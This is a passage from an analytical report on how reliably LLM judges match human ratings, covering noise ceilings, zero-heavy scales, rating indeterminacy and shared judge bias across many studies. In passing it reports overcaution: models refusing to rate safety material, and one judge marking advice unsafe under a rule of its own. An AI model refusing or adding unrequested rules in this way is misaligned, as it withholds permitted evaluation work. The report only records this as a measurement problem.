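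The last column of the table shows a much larger contrast. It estimates how well a single editor would correlate with the average of an equally reliable panel, which approximates the human ceiling. The calculation reverses the Spearman–Brown formula to find one editor's reliability, ρ = R / [k − (k − 1)R], and then takes √(ρR). Mel and Noir do not report k, the number of editors, so ten is an assumption. If that number is roughly right, a judge as good as a typical editor would correlate 0.76 with the panel on depth and only 0.41 on forward looking. A gap that size would not indicate a weakness specific to models, because editors would have it too.

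Even when the reference scores are highly reliable, a perfect judge can correlate with them much better than a typical human does. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency ratings from 80 people. Their average is so reliable that a perfect judge could correlate 0.99 with it, but a single rater correlated only 0.62, close to the 0.60 that the √(ρR) calculation predicted. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) compares 16 models with people on how strongly phrases such as "a defined jawline" suggest a man, a woman or a non-binary person. It reports the models' correlations alongside both the limit for a perfect model and the average correlation between one rater and all the others.

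### What the noise calculation assumes

Spearman's formula treats errors as random and independent. If most editors shared a mistake, such as giving too much credit to a moving headline, the ICC would count the resulting score differences as real differences between articles. If a judge made the same mistake, its correlation with the editors could exceed the limit in the table.

ICC(2,k) is also an imperfect measure of reliability here. It counts differences in editors' strictness as unreliability, although these don't affect a correlation if every editor rates every article, so to that extent the figures in the table are too low. Missing ratings can make ICC(2,k) too high. Cumlin tested it on films that had anywhere from five ratings to hundreds. It gave a reliability of 0.90, but the averages from two separate halves of the raters correlated only 0.73. Those figures would limit a perfect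 judge's correlation with the average ratings to 0.95 and 0.85 respectively. Mel and Noir left out the editors with the fewest ratings before calculating the ICCs, which may have reduced this problem, but the full panel's averages could then be noisier than the ICCs suggest. They also had only 30 articles, while Cumlin recommends at least 50 items, with at least three ratings each, for his own estimate of the limit.

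Even a correct estimate of the highest correlation that noisy ratings allow does not show that noise caused a low one. In Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowdworkers, a perfect judge of coherence could have reached a correlation of 0.89 with the experts and 0.91 with the crowdworkers. The largest judge reached 0.57 and 0.03, and correcting for noise changes these figures only to 0.64 and 0.03. If the editors consistently read "forward looking" as a story about future trends while the models looked for constructive solutions, the editors' ICC could be high and their correlation with the models still poor.

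In *Play Favorites* (2025), LLM judges correlated better with people on the qualities that people agreed about more, such as completeness and helpfulness. The paper concludes that the same qualities are hard for both people and models to judge, but noise in the human ratings would produce some of that pattern even if every quality were equally easy for the models.

Noisy ratings can also make a judge look better than it is when its agreement with people is compared with people's agreement with one another. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) sorted pairs of sentences by how far people agreed on whether one sentence followed from the other. Where everyone had given the same label, Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement, was 1.00 between people and 0.83 between a model and the majority label. Where fewer than 80% had given the same label, the figures were 0.04 and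 0.37, so the model seemed to do better than people. Part of this comes from the sorting itself, the same selection effect that He and colleagues found with disputed items. Elangovan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which even random labels could seem to agree with people better than people agreed with one another when enough items were uncertain.

### Why a pile of zeros makes a judge look strict

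Random errors in human ratings can make a judge look too strict when an article deserves the lowest possible score. Errors above and below the true score usually cancel out, but at the bottom of the scale they can only raise the average. If an article deserves 0 for diversity and one of ten editors mistakenly gives it 3 while the other nine correctly give it 0, the average is 0.3. A judge that correctly gave it 0 would then appear to under-rate it.

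Genuine disagreement among editors has a larger effect. Suppose six of ten editors give an article 0 and the others give 2, 3, 3 and 4. The reference score is the average, 1.2, although no editor gave a 1. A judge that gives the most common score, 0, matches six editors but is 1.2 points below the reference. The same judge would be much closer to the reference on in-depth analysis, where most scores fell between 1 and 3. If ten editors gave two 1s, five 2s and three 3s, the judge would give a 2 and the average would be 2.1.

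Language models may tend to give the most common answer because of how software usually reads their scores. A model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the software often keeps only the most likely one. For example, a model could give 0 a probability of 60%, 2 a probability of 10%, 3 a probability of 20%, and 4 a probability of 10%. Those probabilities would exactly match how the ten editors' scores were distributed, but the software would report 0. Weighting each score by its probability would give 1.2.

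*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the weighted average score with using the most likely score on pairs of chatbot answers. The weighted average predicted people's preferences more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. Using the most likely score also produced many ties, including 35% of pairs when an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored answers from 1 to 9.

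Asking for reasons before the score made the problem worse. When GPT-4o gave a brief explanation first, the average standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. After arguing for one score, a model assigns little probability to the others, so even the weighted average stays close to the most likely score. Mel and Noir's models also gave their reasons first. However, Wang and colleagues studied preferences between chatbot answers, so their results don't show how large the effect would be for news.

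### How a narrow range lowers correlations

When most articles score close to 0, the differences between them are small, and a judge's ordinary errors can hide them. If the editors' averages have a standard deviation of s and the judge adds independent errors with a standard deviation of e, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

If the judge's errors are one point, the correlation is 0.83 when s is 1.5 and 0.60 when s is 0.75, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

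The same thing happens with physical instruments. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* describes a test of a blood-oxygen sensor on healthy young adults. After exercise, the reference device's readings ranged only from 96% to 99%. With so little variation, the correlation between two devices can approach zero even when their readings agree closely.

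*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports a similar case with an LLM judge. People and GPT-4o each marked several models' answers to open-ended questions from Japan's national school tests. On the Japanese-language questions, the correlation between human and GPT-4o marks across models was about zero. The paper attributes this partly to the narrow range of the human marks, which were near 25%, and partly to there being only four questions and to GPT-4o sometimes marking every answer as incorrect.

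Researchers sometimes correct a correlation for a narrow range of scores. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* explains that only people who got a job have performance ratings, so their scores vary less than those of all applicants. If the standard deviation among workers is half that among applicants, the correction can double the correlation. Most news isn't about under-reported communities, and Mel and Noir drew their articles at random from the exchange, so there is no wider group of articles to correct for.

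Researchers could instead choose articles that cover the scale more evenly, but that choice itself raises agreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that such a sample raised its own figures for agreement between people and judges. Correlations from an evenly spread sample would show whether a model can tell a very diverse story from an ordinary one, but they would overstate how well it ranks a normal day's news.

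A narrow range also lowers the editors' own reliability, as *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* notes for managers who rate staff. The ICC falls when the real differences between texts shrink, even if raters are just as careful. If the editors' averages had been equally noisy on every criterion, the ICCs for depth and forward looking would imply that articles differed about 2.3 times as much on depth as on forward looking. But the editors also disagreed more about forward looking, so the range is probably only part of the reason for its lower ICC. Adding the effect of a narrow range to the effect of noise would still count some of the same problem twice.

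### When more than one score is reasonable

So far, we have assumed that each article has one correct score, which the average of the editors' ratings estimates. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Rating indeterminacy means that a single rater can find several scores reasonable because the text lacks context or the criterion is vague. This differs from disagreement between raters. For example, the same editor might accept both 3 and 5 for the story about Sami herders, depending on whether the score counts checklist points or reflects an overall impression.

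Most studies use forced choice, in which a rater has to pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues contrast it with asking for a response set, meaning every answer that the rater considers reasonable. They connect the two with a simple model:

O = Fθ

Here θ is the share of raters with each response set, F is the probability that a rater with a given set picks each answer, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices.

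Suppose raters are asked whether an article is forward-looking, and 20% would accept only "yes", 40% only "no", and 40% either answer. If those who would accept either choose "yes" three-quarters of the time, 50% of the answers will be "yes" (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75). Now suppose a model, asked repeatedly, would accept the same answers in the same proportions, but always chooses "no" when it would accept either. It will answer "yes" 20% of the time. A standard comparison would show a serious disagreement about the article, even though people and the model differ only in how they choose when either answer is acceptable.

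Collecting more forced-choice ratings does not solve the problem. Half the answers would also be "yes" if half the raters were sure of "yes" and half were sure of "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning the instructions settle what to answer in every doubtful case. For a yes/no question, adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable is enough to distinguish the response sets. A scale from 0 to 5 has six answers but 63 possible response sets, so one extra option cannot distinguish them all.

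They then tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. They asked each model for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. The models settled doubtful cases very differently. On fluency, for example, the estimated chance that a model which picked a negative answer would also have accepted a positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

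These differences can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. When Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choices in the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Measured against response sets, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one forced-choice measure, but choosing it would have increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points.

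The human data behind these results are partly simulated. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed response sets under a range of assumptions about how often people would have accepted another answer. The 30% figure shows how bad the problem can get under such assumptions, not how bad it usually is. Their model also assumes that people settle doubtful cases in a fairly uniform way, which may not be true.

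They recommend writing instructions that settle doubtful cases or, where this is impossible, collecting response sets. Researchers who already have forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample of items. In the experiments, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, they suggest comparing whole distributions of answers instead of single "correct" answers.

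Mel and Noir could settle one doubtful case by adding a sentence to the guide on whether an article must be about an under-reported community to earn a point for testimony. They name clearer definitions of the complex criteria as a priority for future work.

### What each explanation predicts

The checklist explanation fits the low diversity scores best. If it is right, the models should rarely have given more than 3 for diversity, and the largest gaps should be on good stories about a single neglected group. It could also explain why models sometimes over-rated short or simply structured articles on in-depth analysis, since a brief item that quotes a named expert and another named source can get most of the five points without much analysis. But the checklist does not explain the low scores on forward looking, unless the exclusion of negative stories caused them. It also doesn't explain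 why models with the same prompt gave such different scores.

If noisy ratings are responsible, correlations should be highest on in-depth analysis, followed by cross-border relevance, diversity and forward looking. This matches the division that Mel and Noir report. The models should also lag no further behind a typical editor on forward looking than on depth. Noise does not explain why the models often scored diversity lower than the editors did, although the many zeros could make some of the noise look like strictness.

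The effect of the zeros is easy to check with the published ratings. If this explanation is right, the models' scores should be closer to the editors' median than to their average, and the under-rating should be worst on articles that most editors gave 0 and a few rated highly. The explanation does not fit the results for cross-border relevance well, because 38.7% of the editors' scores were 0 and yet some models were more lenient than the editors. It also does not fit Command R+'s average of 0.14 on forward looking well. If Command R+ was giving the editors' most common score, that score would have to be 0 on almost every article, which is unlikely because the editors' averages distinguished between articles fairly reliably.

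Rating indeterminacy can explain why some models are lenient on one criterion and strict on another, since each model may settle doubtful cases differently. Without response sets, however, this explanation is compatible with almost any gap. Its one clear prediction is that if editors and models listed every reasonable score for each article, their lists should overlap on most of the articles they had seemed to disagree about.

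These explanations are harder to separate from the one Mel and Noir propose. A model would give a low diversity score if it failed to detect an implied disadvantage, but also if it detected one and followed the instruction to look for specific mentions. One way to distinguish the two cases would be to give the models the editors' guide, which has no such instruction. The score should then rise only if the model had detected the disadvantage.

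## Agreement studies that compare criteria

Researchers outside news have also asked the same LLM judges to score the same texts on several criteria, so their results can show whether the broadcasters' pattern is general. Some studies found the same pattern. In others, judges agreed with people more on how innovative an idea is than on how clearly it is described, or more on an argument's emotional appeal than on whether it has enough support. On essays by language learners, the largest gaps between judges and people were on grammar and spelling conventions.

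### Differences between texts and between criteria

Bavaresco and colleagues cover the widest range of criteria. Their JUDGE-BENCH datasets contain over 70,000 items with human ratings of qualities such as grammaticality, coherence and toxicity. When they averaged correlations with human ratings by quality, every model they plotted did poorly on engagingness. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 led on acceptability and verbosity, while two Mixtral models led on coherence and consistency.

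The poor results on engagingness fit the broadcasters' pattern, since engagement depends on the reader as well as the text. But the datasets cover different qualities, so the average for a quality also reflects the kind of text being rated. Comparing criteria within a dataset avoids this problem and shows much smaller differences. The table gives GPT-4o's Spearman correlations with human ratings.

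| Dataset | Criteria | Average correlation | Standard deviation across criteria | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 6 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| NewsRoom (news summaries) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 4 | 0.35 | 0.06 | Not given |
| Topical Chat (conversations) | 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Persona Chat (conversations) | 4 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's average correlation with human judgments varies far more between datasets than its correlations on individual criteria vary within any one dataset. People agreed with each other about as well on Persona Chat as on NewsRoom, so the limit set by human agreement does not explain the difference between datasets.

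*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) also found large differences between tasks. One judge's scores correlated 0.58 with the average of three human raters on image generation, which had a target to compare the result with. The correlation was 0.17 on an outreach task and 0.16 on inventing acronyms. The human raters also agreed less with one another on these two open-ended tasks, so the paper attributes the lower correlations to the tasks' subjectivity.

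Some low agreement scores arise because models refuse to answer, not because they read poorly. On one set of safety ratings in JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, against a human ceiling of 0.27. Models often refused to rate such material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with randomly chosen ones.

### Studies that find the same pattern

In *Beyond One Path*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing text-based escape games in which the obvious solution fails. At each step, the model writes a thought and chooses an action. An LLM judge used three criteria to score steps that had not immediately succeeded, and two annotators scored a sample of 296.

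| Criterion | What it measures | Spearman correlation with people | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Whether the thought justifies the action | 0.62 | 90% |
| Elaboration | How deeply the thought explains the way the action would work | 0.59 | 86% |
| Originality | How far the action departs from an object's usual use | 0.40 | 77% |

A rater can judge groundedness and elaboration mostly from the written thought, but judging originality also requires knowing how people usually use the object. The result therefore fits the idea that LLM judges have trouble with criteria that depend on information missing from the text. It fits equally well with the explanation Park and colleagues prefer, that originality is more subjective.

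The sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. If the steps were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.30 to 0.49 for originality and 0.51 to 0.66 for elaboration. Noisy ratings are harder to rule out. By Spearman's formula, noise alone could explain the gap between originality and groundedness if the combined reliability of the judge and the annotators on originality were about 42% of what it was on groundedness. That would be a big difference, but the average of two annotators' ratings is much noisier than that of a large panel. Park and colleagues give no figure for agreement between their annotators. They note that the judge's overall pairwise agreement, 84%, is in a range that earlier research considered human-level, but that research measured people's agreement on other texts, which doesn't set an upper limit for agreement on these.

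Research plans show a similar contrast. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three LLM judges and a panel of people chose the better of two plans. Depending on the judge, agreement with the panel's majority was 78% to 84% on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% on whether its execution was clear, where chance is 50%. The judges were also stricter than people when checking individual requirements. They confirmed 89% to 98% of the failures people identified, but often rejected items people had passed.

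Mukherjee and colleagues provide the most direct support. Their LLM judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective criteria for the same answers.

### Agreement among judges on safety criteria

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with one another instead of with people. In such a study, judges could agree because they share a mistake, or disagree even though one of them matches people well.

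GPT-4o Mini answered 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms, and 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gave yes/no verdicts on six criteria. The table shows Krippendorff's α for the English texts, with raw agreement in brackets.

| Criterion | Violence and crime | Decisions and regulated advice |
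|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Safety | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Warnings | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Explanation | 0.52 (77%) | 0.54 (77%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

The violence column looks like a clear case of the broadcasters' pattern. A refusal is usually explicit, and the judges nearly always agreed on it. They agreed on just over half the answers for cultural sensitivity, so the α there is not low just because one label was very common.

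However, the judges may have disagreed about what the question meant. GPT-4o Mini mostly refused the violent requests or gave standard disclaimers, and it is unclear whether a refusal can be culturally sensitive. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of one judge's rationales and found that it sometimes checked whether cultural cues were present and sometimes checked for stereotyping or discrimination. Some other judges were more consistent. Llama 3.3 gave similar verdicts on cultural sensitivity when the same answers were translated into five other languages (α = 0.80), while Gemma 3 did not (α = 0.02).

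The order of the criteria changes in the advice column. Agreement on warnings is poor there, although a warning is as visible as a refusal. Much of the change comes from how common each label was. Raw agreement on helpfulness is 90% in both columns, but α falls from 0.78 to 0.19 because nearly all the advice received the same label. The disagreement on safety has a different cause. Claude Haiku marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, and most of the other judges did not apply that rule. This is a disagreement about policy, so reading more carefully for implied features would not settle it.

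Judges do not always agree less on the more abstract criteria. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found moderate agreement among models on the originality and coherence of university essays but very little on feasibility and pertinence, even though pertinence would seem easier to check against the text than originality.

### Studies that find a different order

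Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) provide an early counterexample in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*. They asked GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now outdated, to rate 304 short arguments from online debates on 15 criteria. Three experts had rated the same arguments from 1 to 3, and students provided a second set of human ratings.

The models agreed with people most on criteria that included credibility, emotional appeal and appropriateness of language, although these require interpretation. PaLM 2's highest α was 0.71, on appropriateness and on whether an argument helps people reach agreement. The models agreed with people least on sufficiency, which is whether an argument gives enough support for its conclusion and answers enough counterarguments. In some comparisons, they disagreed with people more than chance would predict.

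These results do not follow human agreement either. The experts' α was only 0.17 both on appropriateness and on whether an argument answers enough counterarguments. However, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared models with people only on arguments that all three experts, or all three students, had rated the same. For the experts, that left 53 arguments on appropriateness and 136 on answering counterarguments. Having so many unanimous ratings with such a low α suggests that one rating was very common on answering counterarguments. That would also lower the models' α, so their difficulty may be partly statistical.

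A more recent counterexample comes from product ideas. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 expert scores for some 300 ideas that language models had developed from patents. The experts worked in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry. The study gave one of its judges, GPT-5 mini, example scores either from other experts or from the expert whose score it had to predict. All figures below are Krippendorff's α.

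| Criterion | Among language-technology experts | Among materials experts | Judge shown other experts' scores | Judge shown the same expert's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Need validity | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
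| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Specificity is the criterion that can be judged most directly from the text, because it measures whether the description lets a reader imagine a concrete product. Judging innovativeness requires knowing what already exists. Yet the experts and the judge both agreed more on innovativeness than on specificity, the reverse of what the broadcasters' pattern would suggest.

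Experts scored innovativeness only for ideas that had passed minimum scores for specificity and technical validity, so the two criteria did not cover exactly the same ideas. Which criterion shows higher agreement also depends on the measure. Hirota and colleagues compared the ideas that each expert and judge scored above their own median. For judges shown other experts' scores, the Jaccard overlap was 0.75 on specificity and 0.76 on innovativeness, so the difference almost disappeared. Jaccard overlap does not correct for chance, and tied scores can inflate it.

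Seeing the same expert's earlier scores helped the judge most on need validity and market size, which suggests that experts who disagreed on these criteria were often applying their own standards consistently. A low α between a judge and a mixed group of experts can therefore reflect the experts' lack of a shared standard, even if the judge fully understood the text.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) compared an LLM judge's labels for 100 machine-written stories with human labels. The judge seems to have outperformed people on some subjective criteria. Genre had nine categories, while tone (humorous, somber or neutral) and style (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) had three each.

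| Criterion | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and pooled human label |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Style | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Following the prompt | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| No commentary outside the story | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Coherence | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Completeness | 100% | 94.1% |

The judge's agreement with people averaged 85.4% across genre, style and tone, against 84.8% between people, but it did worse than people on tone. Its small lead on the other two criteria is weak evidence that it was better than a person. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos acknowledge that the judge had an advantage because it was compared with a pooled human label, while people were compared only with one another.

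"Diversity" also has a different meaning here, referring to the variety among stories a model writes from the same prompt. The judge labels each story separately, and a formula then gives a higher score to sets with many genres, tones and styles. Ten stories about wealthy bankers could score highly if each was in a different genre. The result does not show that a model can recognise the under-reported communities the broadcasters were looking for.

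In these studies, the criterion closest to the broadcasters' diversity criterion is inclusivity in lesson plans. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), an LLM judge gave plans from every system close to the maximum score for inclusivity. Scores so close together would lower any correlation with people's scores. Mel and Noir's models, by contrast, often gave low scores for diversity, so LLM judges are not strict on every criterion of this kind.

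### Errors on features that readers can check

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that grammar was one of the judges' worst criteria on 6,482 essays by people learning English, which is evidence that visible features aren't necessarily easy for judges. Their best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scored six criteria from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises each error by its square, so missing by two points counts four times as much as missing by one.

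QWK falls when a judge is too strict as well as when it ranks texts poorly. The effects can be separated using

QWK = 2r·s_h·s_j / (s_h² + s_j² + d²)

where r is Pearson's correlation, s_h and s_j are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and d is the difference between their averages. Kucia and colleagues report everything except r. Solving for it gives the last column below, which is approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of the collection.

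| Criterion | QWK | Judge's average minus human average | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.55 |
| Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.44 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.47 |
| Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.50 |

Llama's QWK on grammar is about a third of its QWK on cohesion, but its correlation is only slightly lower. It ranked the essays almost as well on grammar as on cohesion, but its grammar scores were about a point too low. Correcting that offset would raise its QWK on grammar from 0.20 to about 0.49. The spread of human scores was nearly the same on both criteria, so a narrow range does not explain the gap.

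The same calculation changes the result for a second collection of learner essays. QWK was 0.46 for language, 0.39 for organization and 0.39 for content, which looks like a small difference. The implied correlations are about 0.56, 0.42 and 0.42, so the judge ranked essays noticeably better on language, the criterion closest to the surface of the text. The essays therefore partly support the broadcasters' pattern when agreement is measured by correlation, although they look like a strong counterexample when it is measured by QWK.

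Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive grammatical errors when the meaning is clear. They also point out that their prompts said nothing about the writers' age, education or first language, which human raters often take into account. An LLM judge without this information might compare the essays with a native speaker's.

Newer judges are also too strict on these essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a sample from the first collection. People gave a 4 or 5 on 36% of items, but none of the three judges did so on more than 4.2%. The judges matched the human score, rounded to a whole number, on 14% to 30% of items, while individual raters matched the rounded average of their colleagues 51% of the time. Luna matched the human score on 44.6% of essays for cohesion, 5.4%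 for conventions and 1.6% for grammar.

Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the rubric did not state, although they call this exploratory. In their data, the criteria that judges scored most strictly were also the ones on which they fell furthest behind the raters, but correcting each criterion's average removed this link. Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers, reached 51.0% on the same essays in one setup. Its success shows that a model can match the raters from the text and the rubric, but Rao and Callison-Burch cannot explain why it succeeded where the others failed.

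Essay studies also suggest that asking about one criterion at a time helps. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found this for writing by graduate students who use English as a second language, although people still nearly always agreed with one another more than with the models. Mel and Noir used a separate prompt for each criterion, so combining criteria can't explain the broadcasters' results.

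Judges also make mistakes on simpler checks. People agreed on whether each short story was complete, but the judge disagreed with them on about 6% of the stories. In the safety study, GPT-4o Mini sometimes predicted a credit score without any disclaimer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to notice the omission, even though its prompt included a question about warnings. They concluded that it was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it lacked. A similar weakness may contribute to the argument study's low scores on sufficiency, since a rater has to notice missing support or unanswered objections. Dividing features into stated and implied ones therefore leaves out some of what judges miss, because a missing warning is neither.

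### Why these comparisons cannot isolate implied features

A newsroom can use a study that compares criteria to see which scores need checking. If the study reports average differences between judge and human scores as well as correlations, the newsroom can also see whether adding a constant would fix the scores. It can act on both findings without knowing why a judge does worse on one criterion.

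It is hard to isolate the cause because criteria differ in several ways at once. Originality in the escape games depends on background knowledge, people may disagree about it, and highly original actions may be rare. Each of these could lower the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. A human ceiling, meaning the level of agreement among people, helps account for disagreement among raters, but it does not show whether a judge missed implied features or applied a different definition.

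The studies also compare too few criteria to separate these causes statistically. Mel and Noir compared four, two of which they called structural. If the order of the four were random, the two structural ones would take the top two places one time in six. That chance would be higher if researchers chose the labels after seeing the results. With six criteria, as in the safety and product-idea studies, a correlation between abstractness and agreement would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Scoring more texts would make the figure for each criterion more precise but wouldn't add criteria to compare.

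A single agreement figure for a whole criterion averages over different kinds of features. Some are implied but undisputed, like the Harbour Street clinic still being open, and others are visible but disputed, like the readability of code. A better test would compare texts within one criterion. If a judge did worse on undisputed implied features than on stated features that were equally undisputed and equally common, neither subjectivity nor rarity could explain the difference.

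## Whether the gap is noise or a shared bias of the judges

When LLM judges score texts differently from people, each judge may be making its own random errors, or they may all err in the same way. This matters to a newsroom because averaging several judges cancels random errors but keeps a shared bias. The broadcasters' study contains one hint of a shared bias, because six of the eight models put Article 28 in their top five and the editors did not. Mukherjee and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, examined this with far more texts by measuring how closely judges agree with one another and with people.

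### How the study compared judges with people

The main dataset has 1,182 answers by 27 language models to questions about health, money and everyday life. The answers are in Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil and Telugu. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected the ratings for *PARIKSHA* from workers at Karya, an Indian data company, many of them from rural and marginalised communities.

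Three people scored every answer for task quality and linguistic acceptability, each from 0 to 2, and marked yes or no for hallucinations. Task quality is whether the answer does what the question asks, which a rater can usually check against facts. Linguistic acceptability is whether a native speaker would find the answer grammatical and natural. Mukherjee and colleagues class task quality as objective and the other two criteria as subjective. Their five LLM judges were GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

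Like He and colleagues, the researchers compared each judge with a held-out human rater by scoring both against the average of the other two raters. They repeated this with each of the three raters held out in turn and averaged the results.

They also correlated individual judges and raters in pairs. The figures comparing judges with people on the two subjective criteria were calculated for this report from the published percentages.

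| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Judge–person agreement as a share of person–person agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |

On the two subjective criteria, judges agree with one another about as well as people agree with one another, but judges agree with people much less. Random error alone would not produce this. If judges and people were rating the same quality and differed only by independent errors, Spearman's formula implies that the correlation between a judge and a person would be the square root of the product of the correlation between judges and the correlation between people. That is about 0.36 on both criteria, well above the observed 0.24 and 0.21.

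The same formula estimates how closely the two groups would agree without random error. The judges' shared ratings would correlate with the people's shared ratings at about 0.58 on linguistic acceptability, 0.67 on hallucinations and 0.83 on task quality. So the judges share a bias on all three criteria, and it is larger on the subjective ones.

"Bias" here means that the judges order the answers differently from people. Rating answers too low is a separate problem, which a correlation can't detect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges used a narrower range of scores than people, but this does not explain the disagreement. The range was narrowest on task quality, where agreement was best, and adjusting the judges' scores to match the distribution of people's scores hardly changed the results.

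### Agreement as an angle

Mukherjee and colleagues express most of their results as angles, which can be calculated from correlations. When a judge and a person score the same answers, subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores gives two lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths, which is also the formula for Pearson's r.

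Suppose a person scores three answers 0, 1 and 2, and a judge scores them 0, 2 and 1. Both averages are 1, and subtracting that from each score gives the arrows (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). Multiplying the arrows entry by entry and adding the products gives 1. Each arrow has length √2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1/2 and the angle is 60 degrees. The angle is 0 degrees when the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 90 degrees when they are uncorrelated.

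Squaring the cosine gives the share of the variance in the human scores that the judge's scores explain. On linguistic acceptability, the average angle between a judge and the two-rater average is 75.4 degrees. Its cosine is 0.25, so a judge's scores explain about 6% of the variance. On task quality, the angle is 60.7 degrees and the cosine is 0.49, so a judge's scores explain about 24%.

Because smaller angles mean closer agreement, the human ceiling becomes a floor: the angle between a held-out person and the same two-rater average.

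| Criterion | Judge's angle | Held-out person's angle | Variance a judge explains | Variance a held-out person explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 56.4° | 24% | 31% |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 63.8° | 8% | 19% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 64.4° | 6% | 19% |

For a single criterion, the angle adds no information beyond the correlation, and a large angle alone is not a sign of bias. Individual ratings are noisy, so even a held-out person's ratings are 64.4 degrees from those of two colleagues on linguistic acceptability. The judges' ratings are 11 degrees further away, although the judges agree with one another as well as the people do.

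The judges' scores are still related to people's. When the researchers shuffled the human scores 500 times, every judge's scores were closer to the real human scores than to any shuffled version, on every criterion.

### Why adding judges helps only so much

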